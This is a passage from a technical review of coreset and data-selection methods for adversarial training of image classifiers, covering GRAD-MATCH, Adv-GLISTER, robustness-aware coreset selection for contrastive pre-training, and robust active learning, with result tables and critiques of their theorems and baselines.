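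The warm start is a large part of the training. In the CIFAR-10 run with TRADES, the first 30 of the 100 scheduled epochs used all the images. The pseudocode starts the coreset phase at epoch 60, and the timings suggest that the run skipped the epochs in between. It took 52% as long as the full run, whereas training on a coreset for all 70 remaining epochs would have taken about 65%. If so, the run consisted of 30 full epochs and 40 half-size ones, equivalent to 50 full epochs. The warm start would then account for 60% of the images that the network processed, so the experiment doesn't show what a network can learn from half of the data.

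### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Dolatabadi and colleagues extended a convergence theorem for GRAD-MATCH to adversarial training. If L is the total loss under attack, θₜ the weights at step t, and θ* the best possible weights, then after T steps of gradient descent

min over t of L(θₜ) − L(θ*) ≤ Δσ/√T + (Δ/T) · Σₜ Γₜ

Here T is the number of training steps, not the number of epochs between selections. Δ is the maximum distance between the weights and θ*, σ is the maximum rate at which the loss changes, and Γₜ is the matching error at step t.

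The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second, which is Δ times the average matching error, does not. For example, with Δ = 10, σ = 1, 10,000 steps and an average error of 0.05, the bound is 0.1 + 0.5. Training for four times as long halves the first term to 0.05 but leaves the second at 0.5. This is the theoretical reason for choosing a coreset with a small matching error.

A stronger version of the theorem applies when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as steeply as a fixed parabola. The first term then shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and matching errors late in training matter more than early ones, which would favour selecting the coreset more carefully towards the end.

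Both versions assume that the loss is convex in the weights, so that training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Deep networks don't satisfy this. The theorem also assumes that every step of gradient descent uses the whole coreset, whereas networks train on one small batch at a time. Γₜ is the error in the complete gradient at every step, but the method approximates the last-layer error and reduces it only when it selects a new coreset. Finally, the bound concerns the loss on the training images. Because of robust overfitting, even a perfect match to the full gradient wouldn't guarantee a robust network. The theorem explains why the objective is reasonable, but experiments have to show whether the method works.

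### Results on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet-100

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the method with several networks and training losses. Besides CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, they used SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The coresets left out 50% of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 at a time, and 70% of SVHN. This table compares GRAD-MATCH with training on all the images:

| Network, dataset and training | Clean accuracy, all → coreset | Robust accuracy, all → coreset | Minutes, all → coreset |
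|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.41% → 83.07% | 44.19% → 41.52% | 344 → 179 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ PGD | 83.14% → 80.67% | 41.39% → 45.23% | 293 → 148 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN, ℓ2 PGD | 95.32% → 95.57% | 53.02% → 50.41% | 389 → 126 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 86.75% → 84.54% | 45.08% → 47.83% | 2,060 → 1,032 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ PGD | 86.25% → 83.47% | 45.49% → 42.16% | 2,713 → 1,364 |
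| WideResNet, SVHN, ℓ2 PGD | 95.77% → 96.06% | 45.25% → 45.47% | 2,714 → 874 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100, TRADES | 59.92% → 56.48% | 23.74% → 21.92% | 2,366 → 1,360 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ PGD | 67.10% → 65.18% | 40.52% → 40.72% | 855 → 404 |

Coresets consistently saved time. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 to 3 points everywhere except on SVHN. Robust accuracy fell in four settings and rose in four, with no obvious pattern. On CIFAR-10, for example, using the coreset with PGD training raised the smaller network's robust accuracy and lowered the larger one's, while with TRADES the effects were reversed.

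CRAIG was slightly less robust than GRAD-MATCH in all eight settings, usually by less than a point. This fits the theory, since GRAD-MATCH minimises the error directly, while CRAIG minimises only a bound on it. The largest difference was 4 points, for the WideResNet trained with TRADES, where CRAIG reduced robust accuracy and GRAD-MATCH raised it. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, states that the ResNet-18 figures are averages over five runs. If the WideResNet figures come from single runs, some of these differences may be noise.

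All the robust accuracies in the table come from PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, a stronger test than 20-step PGD but weaker than AutoAttack.

The method also works with one-step training. On CIFAR-10, adding GRAD-MATCH to FGSM training shortened the run from 31 minutes to 16. Robust accuracy under PGD stayed about the same (47.9% compared with 47.5%), but clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 82.5%.

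In another experiment, the left-out half of CIFAR-10 stayed in training as clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 80.7% to 84.3%, but robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 40.1%.

### Fewer epochs on all the images

Dolatabadi and colleagues also halved the number of epochs for the WideResNet, both with and without coresets. Combining these results with the earlier ones gives a more useful comparison for PGD training on CIFAR-10:

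| Training data | Epochs in schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 120 | 86.25% | 45.49% | 2,713 |
| GRAD-MATCH coreset | 120 | 83.47% | 42.16% | 1,364 |
| All images | 60 | 86.79% | 48.86% | 1,024 |
| GRAD-MATCH coreset | 60 | 84.28% | 48.98% | 523 |

Training on all the images for 60 epochs gave better clean and robust accuracy than the 120-epoch coreset run, and took less time. The time difference may be misleading, because 120 epochs on all the images took 2,713 minutes, so 60 epochs should have taken about 1,357 minutes, not 1,024. The two sets of runs may have used different hardware or software. But even if the times were equal, training on all the images would have given robust accuracy 6.7 points higher and clean accuracy 3.3 points higher.

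Robust overfitting probably explains this, since both the full-data and coreset networks were more robust after the shorter schedule. It may also explain why some coresets beat full data in the first table, because a coreset run processes fewer images and has less chance to overfit.

On the 60-epoch schedule, the coreset matched the robustness of full data in half the time and lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy. This is the method's best result, but Dolatabadi and colleagues don't compare it with training on all the images for 30 epochs, which would take about as long.

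They did vary how often they selected a new coreset on this schedule. With CRAIG, robust accuracy was 50.1% when they reselected every epoch, 50.3% every five epochs and 48.9% every ten. Reselecting every epoch took 576 minutes instead of 517, a modest amount of extra time for a gain of about a point, if that gain is real.

### Perceptual attacks

Perceptual adversarial training limits perturbations by a learned measure of how different two images look, instead of by ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance, so it is a good test of the claim that coresets work with any attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks this way on CIFAR-10, leaving out 60% of the training data at a time, and on ImageNet-12, a 12-class subset of ImageNet, leaving out 50%. Training took about half as long as with the full data, or slightly less.

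They then tested the networks on attacks that they hadn't used in training. Average robust accuracy fell by less than 2 points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on ImageNet-12, but the average hides large changes on individual attacks. These are the ImageNet-12 results:

| Attack | All images | CRAIG | GRAD-MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 | 57.37% | 51.54% | 51.38% |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | 68.89% | 60.42% | 60.64% |
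| Changes to JPEG compression | 76.25% | 71.79% | 72.15% |
| Small spatial distortions | 19.29% | 37.47% | 35.83% |
| Changes of colour | 46.35% | 44.04% | 45.83% |
| Reported average | 53.23% | 53.05% | 53.17% |

The coreset networks were less robust to four of the five attacks. The average stayed level only because robustness to spatial distortions nearly doubled, and without that attack it would have fallen by about 5 points. (The five figures for full training average 53.6%, not 53.2%, so one of them may be about 2 points too high.)

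The perceptual experiments are also the only ones in which Dolatabadi and colleagues used AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack fell from 37.96% to 33.94% with CRAIG and 34.11% with GRAD-MATCH. Clean accuracy fell by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet-12. The abstract's phrase "a slight degradation" describes the averages better than the AutoAttack results.

### Adv-GLISTER and Adv-GRAD-MATCH

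Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tested two coreset methods with AutoAttack throughout. Adv-GRAD-MATCH matches the gradient of the full training set under attack, much as Dolatabadi and colleagues do. Adv-GLISTER has a different aim. It adapts GLISTER, which looks for the subset that produces the best model for a separate validation set V. *PRISM* (2021) gives the objective in two levels:

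min over S of L(θ_S, V), where θ_S minimises L(θ, S)

Solving this exactly would mean training a network on every candidate subset. GLISTER instead estimates how one gradient step on each example would change the validation loss. For a small step, the loss falls most when the example's gradient has the largest inner product with the validation gradient. If the validation gradient in the four-example case is (1, 3), the inner products are 3 for A, 4 for B, 6 for C and 12 for D, so GLISTER picks D first, whereas GRAD-MATCH picked C. Adv-GLISTER computes the validation loss on attacked images, so it directly targets robustness on data outside the training subset. That seems better suited to the problem than matching a gradient that can lead to overfitting, but it requires setting aside 10% of the training images for validation.

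Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs with TRADES and with MART, a related loss. The coresets left out 70% of CIFAR-10 or 50% of CIFAR-100 at a time, and they selected new ones every 20 epochs. These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack, with the speed-up per epoch in brackets:

| Dataset and loss | All images | Adv-GLISTER | Adv-GRAD-MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 49.06% | 41.61% (3.45×) | 42.19% (3.01×) |
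| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.94% | 39.86% (3.44×) | 40.98% (3.09×) |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 23.39% | 20.57% (1.91×) | 20.42% (1.88×) |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 22.66% | 19.79% (2.02×) | 21.24% (2.00×) |

In the table, training on coresets instead of all the data lowered robust accuracy in all eight cases, by 6 to 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 to 3 points on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy also fell in every case, for example from 82.73% to 77.62% with Adv-GLISTER and TRADES on CIFAR-10. The coresets did better than the full data only under PGD, in a few settings such as Adv-GRAD-MATCH with MART on CIFAR-100. These results don't support the abstract's claim of "similar or superior robust (and clean) accuracy", and Li and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that both accuracies fell.

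Although Adv-GLISTER fits the goal better, it was less robust than Adv-GRAD-MATCH in three of the four settings. Its smaller pool of training images may be part of the reason.

Longer training narrowed the gap between the coreset and full data from 6.9 points to 3.9. After 200 epochs with TRADES on CIFAR-10, Adv-GRAD-MATCH reached 43.63%, compared with 47.53% for full data. About half of the narrowing came from the coreset network improving and half from the full-data network getting worse. A trainer who had enough compute for either would still do better using all the images for 100 epochs.

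Combining the coresets with Bullet-Train, a method that uses fewer attack steps on some images, raised the speed-up on CIFAR-10 to as much as 5.66× but reduced robustness slightly further.

### Why "30% of the data" is misleading

Li and colleagues train a network on 30% of CIFAR-10 at a time, but the subset changes, so the network sees more than 30% over the whole run. If each subset were an independent random draw, five subsets would cover 83% of the images (1 − 0.7⁵) and ten would cover 97%. The real subsets probably overlap more, since the method may choose some images repeatedly. Even so, the results can't show that a trainer could delete the other 70%.

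Increasing the number of coreset selections over 200 epochs from four to nine also raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack, from 40.44% to 42.43% for Adv-GLISTER and from 43.03% to 43.63% for Adv-GRAD-MATCH. This could be because the coresets fit the current network better or because the network sees more images.

A random baseline could help to separate these explanations, but the main tables in both papers lack one, even though Li and colleagues criticise earlier loss-based pruning for doing worse than random selection. Dolatabadi and colleagues do plot a comparison for TRADES, in which GRAD-MATCH has a lower robust error than random selection at every coreset size. This is evidence that selection helps, but only for one training loss. A random baseline matters because gradient matching doesn't always help even in ordinary training. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective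 Backprop* (2023) reports a negative result for using last-layer gradients to choose examples within each batch.

If a method reselects its coreset during training, the random baseline should draw new subsets on the same schedule. A fixed random 30% would cover fewer distinct images over the run, which would give the coreset an unfair advantage. Drawing a new random 30% every epoch for 100 epochs is nearly the same as training on all the images for 30 epochs, with the learning-rate schedule shortened to match.

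### Newer methods for ordinary training

Researchers are still developing gradient-based selection for ordinary training. *GRAFT* (2025) selects examples within each batch. It first reduces the batch to a small table of features and picks examples that together cover as much of the feature space as possible. It then decides how many to keep by checking how well their gradient aligns with that of the whole batch.

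Applying this directly to adversarial training would save little. To compute the batch's gradient under attack, the trainer has to attack every image in it, and with ten-step PGD the attack takes ten of the eleven passes per image. Dropping half of the images afterwards would save only half of the remaining pass, or less than 5% of the total. A coreset that stays in use for many epochs avoids most of those attacks, but it may no longer match the network's gradient by the time it is replaced.

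## Can a coreset be chosen without labels, and does it work on ImageNet?

The gradient-matching methods need a label for every training image because they compare gradients of a classification loss. In *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed a method that needs no labels, and it beat random selection in all their experiments. Their label-free experiment on ImageNet-1K used images shrunk to CIFAR size and had no full-data run for comparison. Their supervised ImageNet-1K experiments are better evidence. In those experiments, leaving out 80–95% of the images at a time lowered robust accuracy after fine-tuning by about 1.5 to 3 points.

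### Robust pre-training on unlabelled images

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The trainer makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, called its representation. The loss is low when two copies of the same image have similar representations and copies of different images don't. For a copy with representation a, whose partner has representation b, it is

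−log( exp(sim(a, b)/t) / Σ exp(sim(a, c)/t) )

where sim is a similarity between −1 and 1, t is a constant, and c runs over all the other copies in the batch, including the partner. Suppose t is 0.5 and there are three other copies. If the partner has a similarity of 0.9 and the other two have 0.1, the loss is 0.34. If an attacker lowers the partner's similarity to 0.3 and raises one of the others to 0.5, it rises to 1.15.

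Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) uses PGD to perturb both copies to increase this loss, then trains the network on the attacked and clean copies. The trainer then fine-tunes the network on a labelled task, which may use different images. Three methods are common: training only a linear classifier on clean images, training only a linear classifier on attacked images, and adversarially training the whole network. The first two leave the pre-trained network unchanged, so they show more clearly how robust the pre-training made it.

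Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) took 42.8 hours to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.2 hours for supervised PGD training, partly because ACL ran for 1,000 epochs instead of 120.

### Robustness-aware coreset selection

Without labels, a trainer can't measure robust accuracy, so Xu and colleagues measure how far an attack can move an image's representation. They call this the representational divergence:

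RD(x; θ) = max over x′ within ε of x of d(h(x′), h(x))

Here h is the network's output and d is a measure of distance, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. TRADES has a similar penalty, but it compares class predictions. A low divergence alone doesn't make a network useful, since a network that gave every image the same representation would have a divergence of zero. The contrastive loss prevents this by pushing the representations of different images apart.

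The method looks for the subset S that gives the lowest total divergence on a separate unlabelled validation set U:

min over S of RD(U; θ_S), where θ_S minimises the ACL loss on S

Like GLISTER, the method judges data by how far one gradient step would reduce the validation loss, which here is the divergence. It selects whole batches greedily:

1. Attack the training images and compute the gradient of the ACL loss for each batch, using only the last part of the network.
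2. Compute the gradient of the divergence on the validation set.
3. Add the batch whose gradient has the largest inner product with the validation gradient.
4. Take one training step on that batch, recompute the validation gradient, and repeat from step 3.

With 50,000 images in batches of 512, selecting 20% of the data requires computing 98 batch gradients and 19 validation gradients, whereas an exhaustive search would have to compare about 10²⁰ ways to choose 19 batches from 98. The method does not recompute the batch gradients as the weights change, which saves time but makes the later choices less accurate.

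### What the optimality guarantee is worth

Xu and colleagues prove that greedy selection comes within a certain distance of the best possible subset. Let D be the total validation divergence after one step on the greedy subset, D* the lowest total that any subset of the same size could give, and kN the number of selected examples. Their theorem then amounts to

D ≤ (1 − e^(−γ)) · D* + kNσ · e^(−γ), with γ = 1/(2σ − 1)

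The constant σ depends on how quickly the losses change with the weights, and it is always above 1. The second term is smallest when σ is close to 1, and even then it is about 0.37 times the number of selected examples. For 20% of CIFAR-10 (10,000 examples), that is about 3,700.

The divergence itself is much smaller than the bound of 3,700. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which worked about as well as KL in their tests, can't exceed 0.69 per image, or 693 over 1,000 validation images, so the bound doesn't rule out any subset. KL has no maximum, but the bound would only rule out subsets whose KL averages more than 3.7 per image.

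Realistic values of σ make this worse. With the paper's learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 validation images and gradients of length at most 1, the formula for σ gives at least 11, and the second term rises to about 105,000.

The guarantee is weak. The standard result for greedy search needs a score that rises with every added example, so the score includes a bonus of σ per example. With σ close to 1, every subset of 10,000 examples scores between 9,307 and 10,000. Greedy search is guaranteed at least 63% of the best score, or about 6,300, which a random subset would also achieve. The theorem gives no reason to prefer this method to random selection, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

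### Results after pre-training on CIFAR-10

In the main experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on all the images for 100 epochs and then on coresets for 900, with a new selection every 20 epochs. These are the results after training a linear classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Share removed at a time | Selection | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours of pre-training |
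|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 78.87% | 39.19% | 42.8 |
| 80% | Random | 72.01% | 29.87% | 11.8 |
| 80% | Coreset | 75.96% | 37.21% | 13.0 |
| 90% | Random | 70.68% | 27.19% | 8.3 |
| 90% | Coreset | 74.67% | 34.30% | 9.3 |
| 95% | Random | 67.45% | 22.96% | 6.5 |
| 95% | Coreset | 72.56% | 32.49% | 7.6 |

Pre-training on a coreset with 80% of the data removed was 3.3 times faster, but it lowered robust accuracy by 2 points and clean accuracy by 3. DynACL, a version of ACL that gradually weakens the random alterations, lost only 0.7 points of robust accuracy. Extending the full-data phase from 100 to 300 epochs raised ACL's robust accuracy to 39.0%, almost the same as training on all the data, and took 19.6 hours in total.

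The robustness also transferred to other datasets. In transfers from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 or to STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, coresets beat random selection at every size. In a transfer from CIFAR-100 to STL-10 with 90% of the images removed, robust accuracy under the strongest of four attacks was 25.6% with the coreset, 24.6% with all the images and 22.7% with random selection.

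ACL with FGSM, a one-step attack, was not a workable alternative because it took 21.7 hours and produced a network with 0% robust accuracy. But there is no comparison with ACL trained on all the images for about 300 epochs, which would take as long as the 80% coreset run.

### ImageNet-1K without labels

For ImageNet-1K, Xu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 200 epochs on four GPUs, using five-step PGD at 8/255 and coresets that each contained 5% of the images. They reduced the images to 32 × 32 pixels. Images at the usual 224 × 224 have 49 times as many pixels, so this experiment only tests the method on a large number of small images.

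They then fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack:

| Pre-training on ImageNet-1K | Hours | Linear classifier, clean images | Linear classifier, attacked images | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive learning, all images | 147.4 | 0.01% | 10.00% | 49.71% |
| ACL, random selection | 94.3 | 15.89% | 27.14% | 50.12% |
| ACL, coreset | 111.8 | 22.45% | 31.13% | 52.21% |
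| ACL, all images | about 650 | not run | not run | not run |

The coreset beat random selection by 4 to 7 points with a linear classifier, but by only 2 points when the whole network was fine-tuned. It was also only 2.5 points ahead of pre-training without attacks. Nieth and colleagues reached 54.2% with the same network design using TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, though they trained for longer and used other improvements. Their result suggests that 52.2% is not strong for this network, but it doesn't show that the pre-training was useless.

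Xu and colleagues estimated the 650 hours for all the images because they considered a full run unmanageable. Without a full run for comparison, we can't tell how much robustness was lost by using the coreset. The researchers also don't report accuracy on ImageNet-1K itself.

The network trains on the 5% coreset for only part of the run. The paper's appendix gives a warm-up of 200 epochs on all the images, which would leave no epochs for the coreset. The reported timings fit a warm-up of 20 epochs. Twenty full epochs plus 180 epochs on 5% of the data are equivalent to 29 full epochs, which would take 94.3 hours, the same time reported for random selection. If the warm-up was 20 epochs, it accounts for more than two-thirds of the images that the network processed.

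### Supervised adversarial training

The same method can select images for supervised training by replacing the ACL loss with one that uses labels. The validation divergence still needs no labels. With half of CIFAR-10 removed, FGSM training took 12 minutes instead of 25. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 41.0–41.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 83.5%. With PGD training and 80% of the data removed, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.1% to 50.9%. The gradient-matching method of Dolatabadi and colleagues reached 50.8% but took 172 minutes, compared with 131 for this method.

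On ImageNet-1K, Xu and colleagues could compare with full data because other researchers had already released networks trained on it. In the first experiment, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 on 32 × 32 images with ten-step PGD, then adversarially fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10. They tested it with 20-step PGD, so these figures are probably higher than AutoAttack would give:

| Share removed at a time | Robust accuracy, coreset / random | Hours, coreset / random |
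|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.68% | 341.7 |
| 80% | 58.13% / 56.46% | 121.9 / 103.4 |
| 90% | 57.69% / 54.95% | 81.9 / 70.2 |
| 95% | 56.87% / 53.53% | 68.6 / 53.6 |

The coreset with 95% of the data removed took slightly less time than random selection with 90% removed, and gave a network 1.9 points more robust. This comparison is fairer than most in this literature because it includes the time spent on selection. But fine-tuning hides some of the damage. When only a linear classifier was trained on attacked images, robust accuracy fell from 50.9% on the full data to 46.9% with 80% removed.

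The second experiment used a ResNet-50 and full 224 × 224 images, but Xu and colleagues measured only clean accuracy on the new tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the network reached 98.1% whether it had been trained on all the images (286 hours) or with 80% of them removed (80 hours). FGSM training on all the images took 10.4 hours and reached 97.5%. There is therefore no result for robust accuracy after coreset selection on full-size ImageNet-1K images.

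### Why did random selection do so badly?

The gaps between coresets and random selection are suspiciously large. In supervised PGD training on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the images removed, the coreset reached 50.9% robust accuracy and random selection 35.7%, although both networks had first trained on all the images for 30 epochs. If the random subset changed every ten epochs, as the coreset did, the network would have trained on about 87% of the dataset during the remaining 90 epochs. Training this way should work much like a shorter run on the full data.

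Since the method chooses among whole batches, whose average gradients differ little, it is also hard to see how selection could add 15 points.

One possible explanation is that the random baseline kept the same subset throughout training. Xu and colleagues say they replaced their selection step with the random selection method in an existing code library, which implies a new subset at each selection, but the results look more like those of a fixed subset. If the subset was fixed, much of the coreset's advantage may come from showing the network a larger number of different images.

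Results from Ramesh and colleagues make this more plausible. With 80% of CIFAR-10 removed and no warm-up, a CRAIG coreset selected once gave 36.1% robust accuracy, no better than the 36.3% from their random subset. Reselecting the coreset every 20 epochs raised this to 40.3%. CRAIG is a different selection method, but here its whole advantage over random selection came from changing the subset.

### Does it scale?

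Xu and colleagues say their method makes ACL efficient on ImageNet-1K. A year later, Nieth and colleagues wrote that such coreset methods do not scale efficiently to large datasets because selection takes too much computation. They cite the paper by Xu and colleagues as an example but did not test its method, and their experiments did not include ImageNet.

Selection added 17.5 hours to the label-free ImageNet-1K run, or 16% of the total, so it didn't make the run impractical. Memory was a bigger obstacle, because the GPUs couldn't hold the gradients of about 2,500 batches at once. Xu and colleagues therefore selected separately within groups of 100 batches. This also reduced the number of inner products per selection from about 300,000 to about 12,000, but the theorem no longer covers the combined coreset.

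The warm-up, twenty epochs on all the images, takes about 65 of the run's 112 hours. Warm-up and selection together take 82 hours, and this time grows in proportion to the full dataset, however small the coreset is. Even with an empty coreset, the run would be only about eight times faster than the estimated full run. The method reduces total time by a roughly constant factor, which is useful at the size of ImageNet-1K, but the time still grows with the dataset.

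Later research has mostly taken other approaches. Ramesh and colleagues use labels to choose their coresets. They tested them on ImageNet-1K, but only with ordinary training and an attack limit of 4/2550, a tenth of the limit they used for adversarial training on ImageNet-100. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, keep all the images but attack only some of them, and they tested only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also keeps every image, and chooses which to attack by how much the network's output changes when the input changes slightly, a measure close to representational divergence.

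Contrastive learning has the same scaling problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) notes that most robustness studies in this area use small datasets such as CIFAR-10, and attributes this to the amount of computation required. Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, reduced the computation without removing any images. They used 16 crops of each image instead of two and, as Shafahi and colleagues had done, used each gradient to update both the attack and the weights.

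On CIFAR-10, pre-training took 97 minutes, compared with 934 for their standard adversarial method, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.6% to 30.1%. Some of their AutoAttack figures need checking, because one network's robust accuracy rises when the perturbation limit doubles, which should be impossible. The 30.1% is well below the 38.7% that Xu and colleagues reached with the same kind of fine-tuning and 80% of the data removed, but their pre-training took 13 hours. On ImageNet-100, the multi-crop method reached 46.3% clean accuracy and 13.9% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

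## Can active learning choose which images to label for a robust model?

In active learning, a trainer has many unlabelled images but can have people label only some of them. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) combined active learning with adversarial training in *Robust Active Learning* and found that the usual rules for choosing which images to label nearly always gave a less robust network than random choice. A rule they designed to pick a representative sample did slightly better than random choice in most tests. But other experiments suggest that robustness depends more on the number of images than on the number of labels.

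### The loop and the selection rules

Active learning repeats a short loop:

1. Have people label a small random set of images.
2. Train a network on the labelled images.
3. Use the network to score the unlabelled images, and select a batch of them.
4. Have people label the batch, add it to the training set, and return to step 2 until the labelling budget runs out.

Guo and colleagues compared eleven rules for step 3:

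| Rule | Images it selects |
|---|---|
| Entropy | Those with the most evenly spread class probabilities pᵢ, measured by −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ |
| DeepGini | Much the same images, measured by 1 − Σ pᵢ² |
| Least confidence | Those whose most likely class has the lowest probability |
| Margin | Those with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes |
| MCP | Those with similar probabilities for the top two classes, spread over different pairs of classes |
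| DeepFool | Those that need the smallest perturbation to change the network's answer |
| Dropout entropy | Those with the highest entropy after averaging ten copies of the network, each missing some random units |
| BALD | Those on which such copies disagree most |
| Expected gradient length | Those likely to change the network's weights most |
| Core-set | Those least similar to the images already labelled |
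| Random | Any image, with equal probability |

Two rules for choosing uncertain images can choose different ones. Suppose the network gives one image probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 for three classes, and another 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The entropies are 0.86 and 1.09, so the entropy rule picks the second image. The gaps between the top two probabilities are 0.05 and 0.10, so the margin rule picks the first.

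In robust active learning, only step 2 changes: the trainer uses PGD training instead of ordinary training.

### Random selection against ten other rules

Guo and colleagues used four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), SVHN and CIFAR-10. They count six network architectures, but one of them, LeNet-5, appears twice, so there are five designs in six pairings with datasets. They repeated each experiment three times and trained 15,105 networks in total. They tested robustness with PGD, a gradient-free attack called Square, and AutoAttack, with a limit of 0.3 for the two greyscale datasets and 8/255 for the others. (The paper also lists 0.3 as the training limit for SVHN and CIFAR-10, which is probably a misprint.)

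With ordinary training in step 2, no rule gave a robust accuracy above 0.20%. These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack after the last round of adversarial training, with the density-based rule that they designed themselves:

| Dataset and network | Share labelled | Entropy | Margin | Core-set | Random | Density-based | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 8% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 53.8% | 63.9% | 67.7% | 76.2% |
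| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 10% | 18.7% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 31.9% | 33.8% | 34.1% |
| SVHN, VGG8 | 20% | 21.6% | 21.4% | 23.7% | 28.2% | 29.8% | 35.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 50% | 29.4% | 31.4% | 32.2% | 35.7% | 35.3% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50% | 32.0% | 33.7% | 34.1% | 37.4% | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 50% | 32.2% | 33.2% | 34.5% | 36.8% | 37.9% | 42.7% |

Random selection beat all ten other existing rules in all six settings. The entropy rule trailed it by 4.6 to 13.2 points. A third of the way through the labelling, the only rule ahead of random selection was expected gradient length on VGG16, by 0.15 points.

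Compared with random selection, the entropy rule raised the clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 92.2% to 94.5% with ordinary training, but lowered it from 75.3% to 71.7% with adversarial training.

Guo and colleagues ran 180 statistical tests, all of which favoured random selection. But their smallest p-value is what the test gives when one rule wins all 48 rounds on CIFAR-10, so they seem to have treated each round as a separate observation. That overstates the evidence, because the rounds aren't independent: each round's training set contains the previous one's. The size and consistency of the gaps are more convincing than the p-values.

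The comparison with full labelling is less reliable. With ordinary training, a ResNet-18 trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 images had higher clean accuracy than one trained on all of them, which reached only 90.7%. The full-data networks may have been trained too briefly. If so, leaving half of the images unlabelled lowers robustness by more than the roughly 5 points in the table.

### Unrepresentative images or hard ones?

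To explain the result, Guo and colleagues measured how far the images chosen in each round differed from the unlabelled pool. For example, they compared the distribution of entropy scores in the selected batch with that in the pool. On SVHN, the selection rules with the largest differences gave the least robust networks. The correlation between difference and robustness averaged −0.65 over the 18 rounds for entropy and −0.56 for margin. They conclude that a good selection should represent the whole pool.

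The difficulty of the selected images could also explain the same data. Images with high entropy or a small margin are hard, and Dong and colleagues found that hard images can harm robust training even when the network has all the labels. None of the eleven rules deliberately picks the easiest images. Such a rule would separate the two explanations, because its selection would be just as unrepresentative but not hard.

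### The density-based rule

Guo and colleagues' own rule, density-based robust sampling with entropy (DRE), works as follows:

1. Compute the entropy of the network's prediction for every unlabelled image.
2. Sort the images into 50 bins by entropy, and find the share of the pool in each bin.
3. Draw images at random from each bin, in proportion to its share.
4. Label them, train adversarially on all the labelled images, and repeat.

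If a bin holds 10% of the pool and the trainer wants 500 new labels, DRE takes 50 images from that bin. Random selection would also take 50 on average, but the number would typically vary by about 7. DRE is therefore random selection with some of the chance variation removed.

After the last round, DRE was 1.1 to 3.8 points more robust than random selection in five settings and 0.4 points less robust on VGG16. A third of the way through, it was ahead in four settings and slightly behind on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026), a study of ordinary active learning, cites earlier evidence that a rule can help at one labelling budget and do worse than random at another, so a result at one budget is weak evidence about others.

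It is hard to see why such a small change in the selection would add several points. The largest gain was on MNIST, where Kaufmann and colleagues' results varied widely from run to run. Guo and colleagues averaged three runs and reported no standard deviations in their main results. DRE may be a real improvement, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the usual rules do harm.

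### Using attacks to find images near the boundary

The DeepFool rule in the first table comes from Ducoffe and Precioso's *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (2018). They wanted to label the images closest to the decision boundary. Nobody can compute that distance exactly for a deep network, so they estimated it with an attack from *DeepFool* (2015) that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction.

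For a linear classifier with two classes, the answer depends on the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, and the smallest perturbation has an exact formula, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives as

η = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

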